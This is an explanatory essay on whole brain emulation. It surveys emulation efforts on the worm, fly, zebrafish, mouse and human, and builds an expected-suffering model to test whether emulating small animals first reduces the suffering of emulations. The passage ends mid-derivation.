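# Emulating Simple Animals First: Does It Reduce the Risk of Suffering?

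## Brain emulation and the proposal to start with small nervous systems

Brain emulation means copying a particular nervous system into software so closely that the copy works as the original does, and for the same internal reasons. Many people in the field hope to copy a human brain one day, but for now they work on a roundworm, the fruit fly, zebrafish larvae and pieces of mouse brain. A faithful copy of a brain that can suffer might suffer too. Some hope that by starting with the simplest animals and working upwards, researchers can make their mistakes on copies that suffer little or not at all.

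Nervous systems consist largely of neurons, cells that signal to one another electrically and chemically. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another, and a connectome is a map of the neurons and synapses in a nervous system. Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain a cat feels when it is scalded. Something can respond to a stimulus without being sentient, as a thermostat does when it responds to heat.

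### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator is a program that reproduces the workings of one machine on another, so that the second can run software written for the first. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applies the word to brains and distinguishes it from "simulation". A simulation reproduces only some features of a system, perhaps just its outward behaviour, while an emulation reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of causes.

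They also gave a formal version. Describe a system by its state x at time t, a rule f that turns the present state and the input I into the next state, and a rule g that reads an output O off the state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if it starts in nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Applied strictly, this definition would disqualify any model of a brain, because even three neurons can form a chaotic circuit, in which two copies that start in slightly different states soon diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a weaker test, which requires only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. A copy that passes may behave differently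 from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) kept the distinction and illustrated it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the structure of the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

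How detailed an emulation has to be remains an open question. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules, and polled the experts at the workshop behind their roadmap. Most of the estimates fell on the fourth to sixth levels. The fourth is a network of neurons that fire in discrete pulses, or spikes, through synapses whose state changes. The sixth adds the concentrations of signalling chemicals and metabolites inside each part of a cell. They treated whether an emulation would have experiences as a separate question. They put "mind emulation" near the top of their scale of success but declined to examine it because, they said, consciousness raised too many conceptual problems.

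In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons requires a brain emulation to have a wiring diagram, some cell types other than neurons, hormones and similar influences, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use, and finds no existing model that has them all. Eon Systems announced a fruit fly emulation in 2026, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports, but Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation research, disputes that the company demonstrated one.

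### What an emulation needs

Building a brain emulation takes recordings of neural activity, a wiring map and a computational model. The recordings have to come from a living animal, since dead tissue shows which neurons connect but not how they behave. Researchers insert electrodes, or they engineer the neurons to make a protein that glows when a cell is active and film the brain through a microscope. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only in a few cells. Filming the glowing proteins covers many more cells but is usually too slow to separate one spike from the next. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of an animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing each cell. The most complete recordings cover roughly half the neurons in the worm and 80 per cent of the brain in the zebrafish larva.

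Technicians map the brain's wiring after the animal has died. They fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The resulting map gives a good account of which neurons connect but a poor one of how strongly, because electron microscopy reveals little about the receptors and ion channels that set the strength of a synapse or the excitability of a cell.

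A computational model gives each neuron equations for turning inputs into firing, and modellers must fill in the values those equations contain. Schons estimates that a single neuron with a few synapses needs hundreds of these values, at least. Modellers adjust them until the model's activity resembles recordings of real neurons. They then test the model on recordings they didn't use for fitting, or connect it to a simulated body and compare its behaviour with the animal's. Where recordings are missing, they infer the values or guess. Biologists published the wiring of a worm with a few hundred neurons in 1986, but it still has no emulation because too little of this data exists. There was already enough computing power, since Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons.

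Most of the work concerns five species. The neuron counts below come from the web edition of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025*.

| Animal | Neurons (approximate) | Wiring map so far |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm 1 mm long | 300 | Complete, for several individuals |
| Zebrafish larva, 5 to 7 days old | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged; tracing and correction under way |
| Fruit fly (*Drosophila*), adult | 140,000 | Complete |
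| Mouse, adult | 70 million | Dense map of one cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human, adult | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex |

The steps between these animals are very uneven. The fish larva and the fly have almost the same number of neurons, the mouse has 500 times as many as the fly, and a human has about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. The larva has fewer neurons than the fly but, as a vertebrate, is a closer relative of humans. Emulating small nervous systems first would therefore put the larva before the fly, while emulating distant relatives first would reverse that order.

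### Where the order came from

Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, and Bostrom, a philosopher, wrote their roadmap after a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. They expected the work to fall into two phases. In the first, researchers would develop scanning and modelling techniques and find out what level of detail an emulation needs. The second would begin once an automated pipeline could turn a tissue sample into a running model. The main problem would then be scale, and the roadmap's sequence of animals is a way to tackle it.

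The sequence starts with a eutelic animal, whose nervous system has a fixed set of cells, such as *C. elegans*. The next animal is an invertebrate that learns, either a snail or an insect. Experimenters can train this animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation retains the training. Emulating mice or rats would then prove that the method works on the anatomy of a mammalian brain. Emulating larger mammals, the last step before humans, would show how well individuality, memory and skills survive the process.

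All of these reasons are technical. The closest to an ethical reason is a mention of "safety concerns" at the large-mammal step, which probably means safety for the first human subjects, since the next step is a human being. The organisers had left ethics for later workshops. They also didn't treat the order as binding. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might be unnecessary to begin with a eutelic animal, because the worm's neurons are so small that electrical recording is difficult. In choosing an animal, they considered existing knowledge, the size of its research community, the chance of funding and practical convenience, but did not list what the animal might feel.

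In their 2025 survey, Zanichelli and colleagues give similar advice. They want complete, matched data from worms, zebrafish larvae and flies, so that researchers can find out which biological details matter before they fund work on a mammal. They describe this as "de-risking" the larger projects, by which they mean reducing the risk of a costly failure. Like the roadmap, the survey leaves ethics aside. Its second recommendation is to develop mammalian-scale mapping and computing as well, with no call to delay work on mammals in the meantime.

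Sandberg's later work addresses animal suffering, which he had already discussed at a 2013 congress in New York. Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes him telling the audience, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." He was concerned partly about living animals. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports from the same talk that virtual laboratory animals might one day replace real ones, but that getting the virtual ones right will probably require experiments on real ones first.

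The academic version followed a year later in Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), which treated the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposed judging their treatment by analogy with the real animal. By this analogy, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggested giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

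He seems to have offered the order of animals as a forecast. Sloat reports his prediction that the first attempts would use animals with well-defined nervous systems, such as pond snails and fruit flies, followed by vertebrates such as mice. The publisher's summary of the paper, *Can software suffer?* (2014), likewise mentions "initial experiments on the simplest animals" as the point where the ethical questions begin, but does not present them as a remedy. The safeguards he proposed do not depend on the order either, since a laboratory that began with a mouse could also use virtual painkillers.

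Press coverage of his paper comes closer to treating small animals as safe to emulate. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* explains that animals will probably be emulated before humans because their brains are smaller, simpler and easier to get. It adds that an emulated worm or insect would cause little worry, since even strict laboratory rules place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, and that the real question arises with mammals. This is a fair description of the rules, but they reflect how much protection legislators have given insects, which is poor evidence about what insects feel.

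Nobody seems to have published a full argument that emulating animals from small to large would reduce suffering, so the case for starting small has to be pieced together. The philosophers who worry most about artificial suffering have mainly debated whether to build minds that might suffer, and under what safeguards. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reviews several of them, including Thomas Metzinger, who wants a ban on research into artificial consciousness, and John Basl, who prefers milder precautions. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint from March, was prompted by the planned move from fly to mouse, but it argues that digital suffering can now be measured.

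### The case for starting small

The simplest reason to start with small, simple animals is that they are less likely to be sentient. Sandberg told Live Science that he was switching off his office computer one evening when he realised he was also deleting a neural network, and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he was squashing as he crossed the floor, though a sufficiently complex one might deserve concern. Many people would apply the same reasoning to a worm with 300 neurons but would be less comfortable applying it to a mouse.

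Simple animals may also suffer less if they suffer at all. This is a separate claim, because someone could be quite sure that a fly feels pain and still think that its worst possible pain is mild compared with a mouse's.

The remaining reason to start with small nervous systems is that researchers can learn from their mistakes on worms and flies and avoid repeating them on mammals. Early emulations will be defective, with wrong synapse strengths or missing senses, and if they are sentient, the defects may hurt. Metzinger compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered with cognitive and emotional deficits, who would have no one to speak for them on any ethics committee.

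That last reason works if somebody is going to emulate mammals anyway, because lessons from flies can then spare mice, but it works much less well if success with flies leads to the mouse project. Zanichelli and colleagues expect something like this to happen. They see a validated emulation of a small animal as, among other things, a way to justify the large investments that mammals will require.

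The main worry is that a laboratory could run enormous numbers of small-brain emulations, because each needs little computing power. Schons estimates that consumer gaming hardware can run a model with as many neurons as a fly, while matching the neuron count of a mouse would take about 20 graphics processors and that of a human 20,000. Insects may well be sentient. If they are, a little suffering in each of a great many emulated flies could add up to more than the suffering that emulating flies instead of mice was meant to prevent.

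## The order emulation projects have followed, from OpenWorm to the mouse cortex

Biologists have mapped the wiring of nervous systems roughly from small to large, but modellers have not simulated them in that order. They simulated rat and mouse brain tissue, and a whole human cerebellum, before anyone had finished mapping the fly's brain.

| Animal | Wiring map | Early large models |
|---|---|---|
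| *C. elegans* | 1986, complete | 2005, movement only; from 2011, whole animal |
| Zebrafish larva | Whole brain imaged by 2022, tracing unfinished | 2024, single circuits |
| Fruit fly, adult | 2024, whole brain | 2019, about 15 per cent of the neurons; 2024, whole brain |
| Rat and mouse | 2025, one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | From 2005, rat cortex; 2007, a claimed mouse brain |
| Human | 2024, about one cubic millimetre of cortex | 2021, cerebellum; 2024, whole brain |

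All of these models are simulations. The crudest needed little more than a powerful computer and some average figures about brain tissue, so their makers could start with any animal.

### The worm

John White and colleagues published the worm's map in 1986 after about 15 years of work. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, too little for the task, so they traced the neurons across printed micrographs with coloured pens. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons) and 2,000 connections to muscle. They had to combine images of five animals, including a larva and a male, so the map describes no single worm. This matters because as many as 40 to 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

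OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, set out to turn the map into a complete simulated animal. Its members connected a model of the nervous system to a simulated body and modelled the neurons at several levels of detail. Experimenters had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, the pores that carry electric current through a cell's membrane, so the modellers took many values from other species. The neurons sent signals to the muscles but received none from the body, so the simulated worm could not react to touch. It crawls, but it doesn't follow smells, seek a preferred temperature or learn.

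In 2014 Timothy Busbice, one of OpenWorm's founders, used the worm's wiring to control a Lego robot. A sonar sensor replaced the worm's nose, and wheels replaced its muscles. The robot stopped and reversed when it neared an obstacle. This was a good demonstration but a weak test, because a very simple circuit can make a robot back away from a wall.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, added the missing feedback. As the simulated worm moves, its sensory input changes, which affects its next movement. It zigzags towards a chemical source as real worms do, and removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs its forward movement. Zhao and colleagues modelled 136 of the worm's 302 neurons in great detail, with 14 types of ion channel, but checked only five neurons individually against electrical recordings. They chose synapse strengths that made the network's overall activity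 resemble that of a real worm, and quite different sets of strengths might also do this.

Forty years after White's map, the main obstacle to a full worm emulation is still recording from the animal. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second while its body bends into loops, and Schons reports that no existing algorithm can follow all of these shapes. The best recordings of freely moving worms therefore cover less than a third of the neurons. Boyden and Körding (2025) add in *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* that existing datasets are too small and come from different worms, which makes it hard to relate wiring to activity. They propose stimulating neurons in a living worm while recording all the others, then mapping the same animal's wiring and molecules. If this works, they would extend the method to zebrafish larvae, mice and perhaps humans.

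Even a perfect wiring map would leave out much of the worm's signalling. Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated neurons in the worm's head and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they don't touch. No simulation of the worm yet includes the largest family of these chemicals, the neuropeptides.

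Another approach is to learn the patterns of activity from recordings without modeling the mechanism. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on data from 284 worms and could predict activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. At the rate their models improved with more data, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fly, and how a map becomes a running model

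The fruit fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, yet modellers have arguably got further with it. Winding and colleagues published a map of the larva's brain in 2023. Davi Bock's laboratory took 21 million images of the adult brain, according to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026). When the images appeared in 2018, a person needed about 11 hours to reconstruct one neuron. Better software cut the proofreading to about 19 minutes per neuron, and in 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the finished map after 33 person-years of corrections.

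Philip Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a running model the same year, using about 127,400 proofread neurons and the 50 million synapses between them. The map shows where the synapses are but not whether each one excites or inhibits the receiving cell, so the team used software that predicts each neuron's signalling chemical from the appearance of its synapses under the microscope. They treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and those that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as excitatory, although their effects in a real fly are subtler.

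Every neuron in the model then follows the same rule, which modellers call "leaky integrate-and-fire". Input pushes the neuron's voltage up or down. When the input stops, the voltage leaks back to its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and resets. For a neuron i with voltage v and resting voltage r, the rule between spikes is:

τ dv(i)/dt = r − v(i) + g(i)

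Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks, and g is the input the neuron is receiving, which fades within milliseconds. Whenever another neuron j fires, g(i) changes by:

W × n(i,j) × s(j)

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory, and W is the strength of a single synapse. A neuron with 30 synapses onto a cell therefore affects it three times as strongly as a neuron with 10.

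The model uses the same W for every synapse, and W is the only value Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts reached about 80 per cent of its maximum firing rate. They took the remaining constants from earlier measurements and modelling studies.

The researchers made selected taste or touch neurons in the model fire and followed the activity through the network. They compared the results with recordings from real flies and with experiments in which they had switched the corresponding neurons on or off. The model matched 91 per cent of 164 experimental results. It also led them to discover that one class of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

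This is a remarkable score for a model with one fitted constant, and it suggests that wiring determines much of how a fly feeds and grooms. But biologists already understood both circuits well, and other behaviour may depend more on what the model omits, such as gap junctions, learning and a body. Its neurons are also silent until stimulated, whereas a living brain is always active. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, nobody has yet simulated a fly's whole brain with every neuron active at its natural resting level.

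Eon Systems, where Shiu also works, gave the model a body in March 2026. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes how it combined Shiu's brain model with an existing model of the fly's visual system and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few output neurons and moves the body accordingly. The virtual fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean its antennae when simulated dust builds up, and begins to feed.

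The brain model accounts for less of this behaviour than a video of it suggests. Its output neurons trigger turning, speeding up or grooming, but separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, control the legs. Eon uses only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from a fly's brain towards its body, and the team chose by hand how strongly each one affects movement. The team describes the visual input as "decorative" for now because it barely influences what the fly does. Hunger, hormones and learning are largely absent. Eon describes these limits more openly in its own account than the publicity for the "complete" emulation did. The Decoder reported that publicity, along with a plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years.

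A newer map may help supply the missing connection between brain and legs. In September 2026 Google and the HHMI Janelia research campus published the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, the largest brain map so far according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. It covers about 166,000 neurons, about 33,000 of them in the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to the spinal cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that software engineers soon had a model of it playing the video game *Doom*. Even with better maps, emulations still need testing. Carboncopies maintains that nobody has a validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

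### The zebrafish larva

Research on the zebrafish larva, by contrast, has produced good recordings but no finished wiring map. The larva is transparent, so a microscope can film most of its brain while it is alive. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours as it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual scenes, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the wiring map in 2026, after more than $10 million of spending since 2019. In September 2026 Google Research still described its work on fish as ongoing. Proofreaders were still correcting the zebrafish maps when Zanichelli and colleagues surveyed them, so Carboncopies seems premature in listing the zebrafish among the animals with complete connectomes.

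Existing fish models cover single circuits or leave out the wiring. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) used a map of about 3,000 neurons to model how the larva holds its eyes in position. The model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position. Liu and colleagues (2024) modelled the response that keeps a larva in place in a current and installed the model in a swimming robot, which used vision to hold its position in moving water. Immer and colleagues (2025) predicted activity across most of the brain from the film of the 70,000 neurons, without any wiring, body or explicit sensory input.

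Once the map is ready, the larva will be the first vertebrate for which researchers have both the wiring and the activity of most of one individual's brain. Schons thinks it is the most likely candidate for the first good emulation of a brain with under a million neurons. If he is right, researchers may emulate a vertebrate before they emulate the fly.

### Mammals before the fly

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project began simulating rat cortex in Lausanne in 2005, 19 years before the adult fly map. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recounts that IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha claimed a mouse brain simulation in 2007 and announced a cat brain simulation in 2009. Markram, who had promised in a lecture that year to simulate a human brain within ten years, sent IBM an angry letter about the cat announcement.

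Blue Brain's modellers had no wiring map, so they generated one. They filled a virtual block of tissue with neurons of 60 shapes, at densities measured in real brains. The program identified possible synapses wherever the branches of two neurons came close enough, then removed some until the density of synapses matched the data. The version published in 2024 has 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its spontaneous activity and its response to simulated whisker movement resemble those of living cortex.

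The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that such a model is realistic only in a statistical sense. Real neurons may connect by rules that depend little on distance, and a model with the wrong connections can still produce plausible activity. The tests were also less strict than they sound, because some of the data came from parts of the cortex other than the one the model represents.

In 2013 the European Commission backed a much larger successor, the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested its management and narrow aims the following year. The project later concentrated on brain atlases and shared computing tools, and ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

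Other groups did run models with as many neurons as a human brain, mainly to see whether computers could handle them. In 2021 Yamaura and colleagues published a human-scale model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, which ran 578 times slower than real time on Japan's K supercomputer. A team at Fudan University followed with a model of all 86 billion neurons in the brain. They based the model's connections on a scan of one author's head, at a resolution that Schons calls a million times coarser than the width of a cell. After tuning, the model reproduced much of the brain-scan signal from a visual task. That signal averages over huge numbers of neurons, so the match is weak evidence that the individual neurons behave correctly.

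The mouse models are based on better data. Billeh and colleagues (2020) at the Allen Institute built a model of a column of visual cortex with about 52,000 detailed neurons and tuned it to recordings from live mice. The model's firing rates and preferences for moving patterns resembled those in the recordings. A later study found that the model got the pattern of electrical currents across the layers of the cortex wrong, and corrected this by changing the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

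The MICrONS consortium then produced a real map of such tissue, published in 2025. Its members recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then imaged the surrounding cubic millimetre, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Most of the tracing is still automatic. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Wang and colleagues (2025) used recordings alone to train a neural network to predict how individual neurons in the same region respond to films. The network needed only partial retraining to work on another mouse.

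In November 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on the Fugaku supercomputer. Since nobody has mapped more than a small part of the mouse cortex at the level of synapses, most of the connections in this model have to be estimates.

Modellers have also simulated monkey cortex. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) built a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque's cortex, with about 4 million spiking neurons. Researchers have mapped the cortex's synapses only in small samples. Wildenberg and colleagues (2020) imaged a thin block of macaque cortex and found that its neurons receive two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than mouse neurons do. Images of a whole macaque brain at synaptic resolution would take up about 200 times as much storage as those of a mouse brain.

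Interest in human models has continued regardless. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) sets out a plan to predict human brain activity from magnetic scans of people watching, listening and remembering. The team expects to spend five years collecting data. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the model is feasible or useful. The model would not be an emulation, because these scans cannot distinguish individual neurons.

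### What decided the order

Researchers mapped smaller nervous systems first because of the cost. White's team spent about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. At that price, mapping the fly's brain would have cost more than $2 billion. The cost per neuron has since fallen to about $100 for small animals. Mouse neurons remain much more expensive because a proofreader can take 40 hours or more to check one neuron's long branches, compared with less than half an hour for a fly neuron.

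This limit did not apply to simulations, because modellers could estimate what nobody had measured. They could therefore choose an animal for its medical or scientific interest, which favoured mammals. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the mouse as the most widely used model animal in medicine and see little clinical use for models of flies or fish larvae. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) committed $150 million over five years to BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme to develop ways of mapping connections across whole brains. Two of its projects each aim to map up to ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain. The one led by Harvard seems to have lost its NIH funding when the agency's priorities changed in 2025, but has apparently continued.

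AI was an attraction as well as medicine. In 2016 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, set up MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks) to improve AI by studying the cortex, which insects don't have.

None of these funders waited for a working emulation of a worm or fly, and mammal research has gone ahead alongside work on small animals for two decades. This weakens the hope that early mistakes will be confined to small animals. But most of the mammal research has produced maps and coarse simulations. More faithful models need more complete data, so the first real emulation will probably still be of a small animal, whether or not anyone chooses one for ethical reasons.

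### Costs and dates

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, concludes that emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, small fish and bees, could arrive within the decade. It estimates that such a project would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and a mouse emulation $1 billion or more. Schons, who led the survey, is slightly more optimistic about small brains and suggests that emulating one would cost about $100 million and take three to eight years. He expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, provided that a small-brain emulation succeeds first, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars.

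These are guesses based on trends and conversations with experts. Schons says the mouse could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and he allows an extra 20 to 50 years for the human. He also doubts that AI will speed up the process dramatically, because many of the slow steps involve handling tissue.

Cost estimates for the mouse map alone have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, put imaging at $200 million to $300 million and proofreading at $7 billion to $21 billion, with up to 17 years of work. Google has since released software that, according to Schons, reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That would cut Wellcome's proofreading estimate to about $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks a mouse map is possible in about five years for $100 million, although in the same essay he also puts the cost of the first one in the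 low hundreds of millions.

A cheap mouse map would weaken the financial reason for starting small, but it would not supply the recordings an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all 70 million neurons of a mouse at once. Modellers would have to infer the neurons' behaviour from their structure and molecules, and the obvious way to learn how is to start with a fly or a fish, where they can check their inferences. A company in a hurry could skip this step and fill the gaps with guesses, as Blue Brain did. Fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, by the survey's estimate, so a single wealthy backer who preferred to start with mice could change the order.

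## How expected suffering adds up over a sequence of emulations

Nobody knows whether an emulated fly or mouse would suffer, so we have to use expected suffering to compare a backer who begins with mice to one who begins with flies. Expected suffering is the amount of suffering in each possible case multiplied by the probability of that case, summed over all cases. For example, a one in ten chance of an hour's pain counts as six minutes of pain.

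Call all the emulation work on one kind of animal a stage, and one execution of a model, from start to stop, a run. The expected suffering of a stage is then:

N × T × p × q × w × s

N is the number of runs, T is the subject-time per run (the time that passes for the simulated animal), p is the probability that the animal is sentient, and q is the probability that its emulation is sentient if the animal is. The worst suffering the animal is capable of has intensity w, on a scale where a mouse's is 1, and s is the average share of that intensity that the runs produce. The expected suffering of the whole sequence is the sum of the expected suffering at each stage.

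Suppose, purely for illustration, that a laboratory makes 10,000 fly runs and 1,000 mouse runs, each lasting ten minutes for the animal. Let p be 0.3 for flies and 0.95 for mice, and let q be 0.5 for both. Let a fly's worst suffering be 0.01 of a mouse's, and let the average run produce a fifth of the animal's maximum. The stages come to:

Flies: 10,000 × 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 30

Mice: 1,000 × 10 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 = 950

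The unit is one minute of the worst suffering a mouse can feel, so this sequence has an expected total of 980 such minutes.

### What each factor counts

Multiplying by the number of runs assumes that running an emulation twice creates twice as much experience. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, accept this even for identical runs. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, had already defended the idea by imagining someone about to copy a brain in severe pain. If the copy added no experience, the pain would be no reason not to make it, which is hard to believe.

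Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, takes the opposite view. He imagines a person and a duplicate who exchange their bodies bit by bit. They don't seem to swap places at any single step, yet by the end they seem to have done so, and Zuboff concludes that one person occupied both bodies all along. Bostrom answers that there were two matching streams of experience throughout. The dispute probably makes little difference to emulation work, because the runs in a parameter sweep use different values, so they would differ and count separately on either view. On Zuboff's view, only exact repeats, such as reruns to reproduce a bug, would drop out of the total.

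The formula uses subject-time because, as Bostrom and Shulman argue, running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. So a run that takes hundreds of times longer than real time, as the Japanese cerebellum model did, counts the same as a fast run of the same computation.

It is harder to say whether a second lasts as long for a fly as for a mouse. Schukraft, writing for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on animal welfare, notes that small animals with fast metabolisms tend to process information faster, at least on some measures. A hummingbird might therefore experience a minute of pain as longer than a human would. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether a pain's duration should be measured objectively or subjectively.

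*Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical note by Duffy for the same organisation, deals with this using flicker fusion frequency, the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady. Duffy assumes a 28 per cent chance that this rate matters to how much an animal can feel. On that basis, an animal with four times the human rate would count for 1.84 times as much per second as a human (0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 4). This correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the other factors.

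Estimates of p vary so much that it matters whether we use the median or the mean. Duffy simulated the evidence 10,000 times for each of 18 kinds of animal. For fruit flies she got a median probability of 0.329 and a mean of 0.451. For *C. elegans* the median was 0.004 and the mean 0.068, which is 17 times as high. Expected suffering depends on the mean. The median doesn't reflect how high the probability might be in the less likely cases, which account for most of the expected suffering for worms.

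Sandberg's rule of treating an emulated animal like the real one means acting as if q were 1. Someone who doubts that software can feel anything would choose a much lower q.

Most attempts to compare w across species start from the welfare range, the distance between the best and the worst an animal can feel. Rethink Priorities published estimates of this range for 11 farmed species. But only the part of the range below zero matters for suffering. An animal whose welfare runs from −9 to 1 has the same range as one whose welfare runs from −5 to 5, but it can suffer nearly twice as intensely. The ratio of two animals' welfare ranges is a fair substitute for the ratio of their capacities to suffer only if the same proportion of each range is below zero.

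The organisation's headline medians, such as 0.515 for pigs and 0.013 for black soldier flies on a scale where a human's range is 1, already include the probability of sentience. Using these figures for w and then multiplying by p would discount the flies twice for the chance that they feel nothing.

The share, s, depends on what happens during a run. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a chicken's range is 10 per cent of a human's, birds in conventional cages are on average half as badly off as they could be, and cage-free birds are a quarter as badly off as they could be. Moving a bird out of a cage then prevents suffering worth 25 per cent of 10 per cent, or 2.5 per cent of the human maximum, for as long as the difference lasts. An emulated mouse that dozes in a virtual nest might have a share near zero, while a failed run with constant seizures might have a high one. Pleasant moments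 count as zero here, so contented mice do not offset the suffering of another mouse.

### Why order alone changes nothing

Multiply T, p, q, w and s together and call the result v, the weight of one run. A sequence of stages then has the total:

N(1) × v(1) + N(2) × v(2) + N(3) × v(3) + ...

Suppose that researchers will complete every stage whatever the order, and that earlier stages don't affect the number of runs in later ones or the weight of those runs. Then the order of the stages doesn't change the total expected suffering. In the example, the total is 980 whether flies come first (30 + 950) or mice do (950 + 30).

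Emulating flies before mice does not by itself reduce total expected suffering. Flies may well be less likely to suffer than mice, and may suffer less intensely, so a fly run adds less expected suffering than a mouse run. But it adds the same amount whether it comes first or last, and the mice still suffer as much as they would have otherwise. Order can matter only if an early stage reduces the number of runs or defects in later stages, or if people stop or change course along the way.

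The chance of stopping early can make the order of the stages matter even if nobody learns anything from the first one. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the money runs out after the first stage. Starting with flies gives an expected total of 30 + 0.8 × 950, or 790 minutes. Starting with mice gives 950 + 0.8 × 30, or 974 minutes. It is better to start with the stage that involves less suffering, because the other may never happen. That isn't necessarily the stage with the smaller animal. If flies could suffer as intensely as mice, the 10,000 fly runs would come to 3,000 minutes, and starting with mice would be better.

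A laboratory that began with mice would presumably also make fewer mistakes with flies. If both stages are going to happen, starting with flies is better when the mouse runs it avoids have more total weight than the fly runs avoided by starting with mice. With the original numbers, a mouse run has a weight of 0.95 minutes and a fly run 0.003 minutes, so avoiding 10 mouse runs (9.5 minutes) would be better than avoiding 2,000 fly runs (6 minutes).

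### When adding a fly stage reduces suffering

The case for starting small faces a harder test if the fly stage would not otherwise take place. Suppose a laboratory could go straight to mice and make M runs, or make F fly runs first and learn enough to save R of the mouse runs. The two totals are:

Mice only: M × v(mouse)

Flies first: F × v(fly) + (M − R) × v(mouse)

Subtracting M × v(mouse) from both shows that the fly stage lowers the total only if:

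F × v(fly) < R × v(mouse)

The fly runs, multiplied by the weight of each, must come to less than the mouse runs saved, multiplied by the weight of each. Dividing both sides by R × v(fly) gives the greatest number of fly runs that a laboratory can afford for each mouse run it saves:

F / R < v(mouse) / v(fly)

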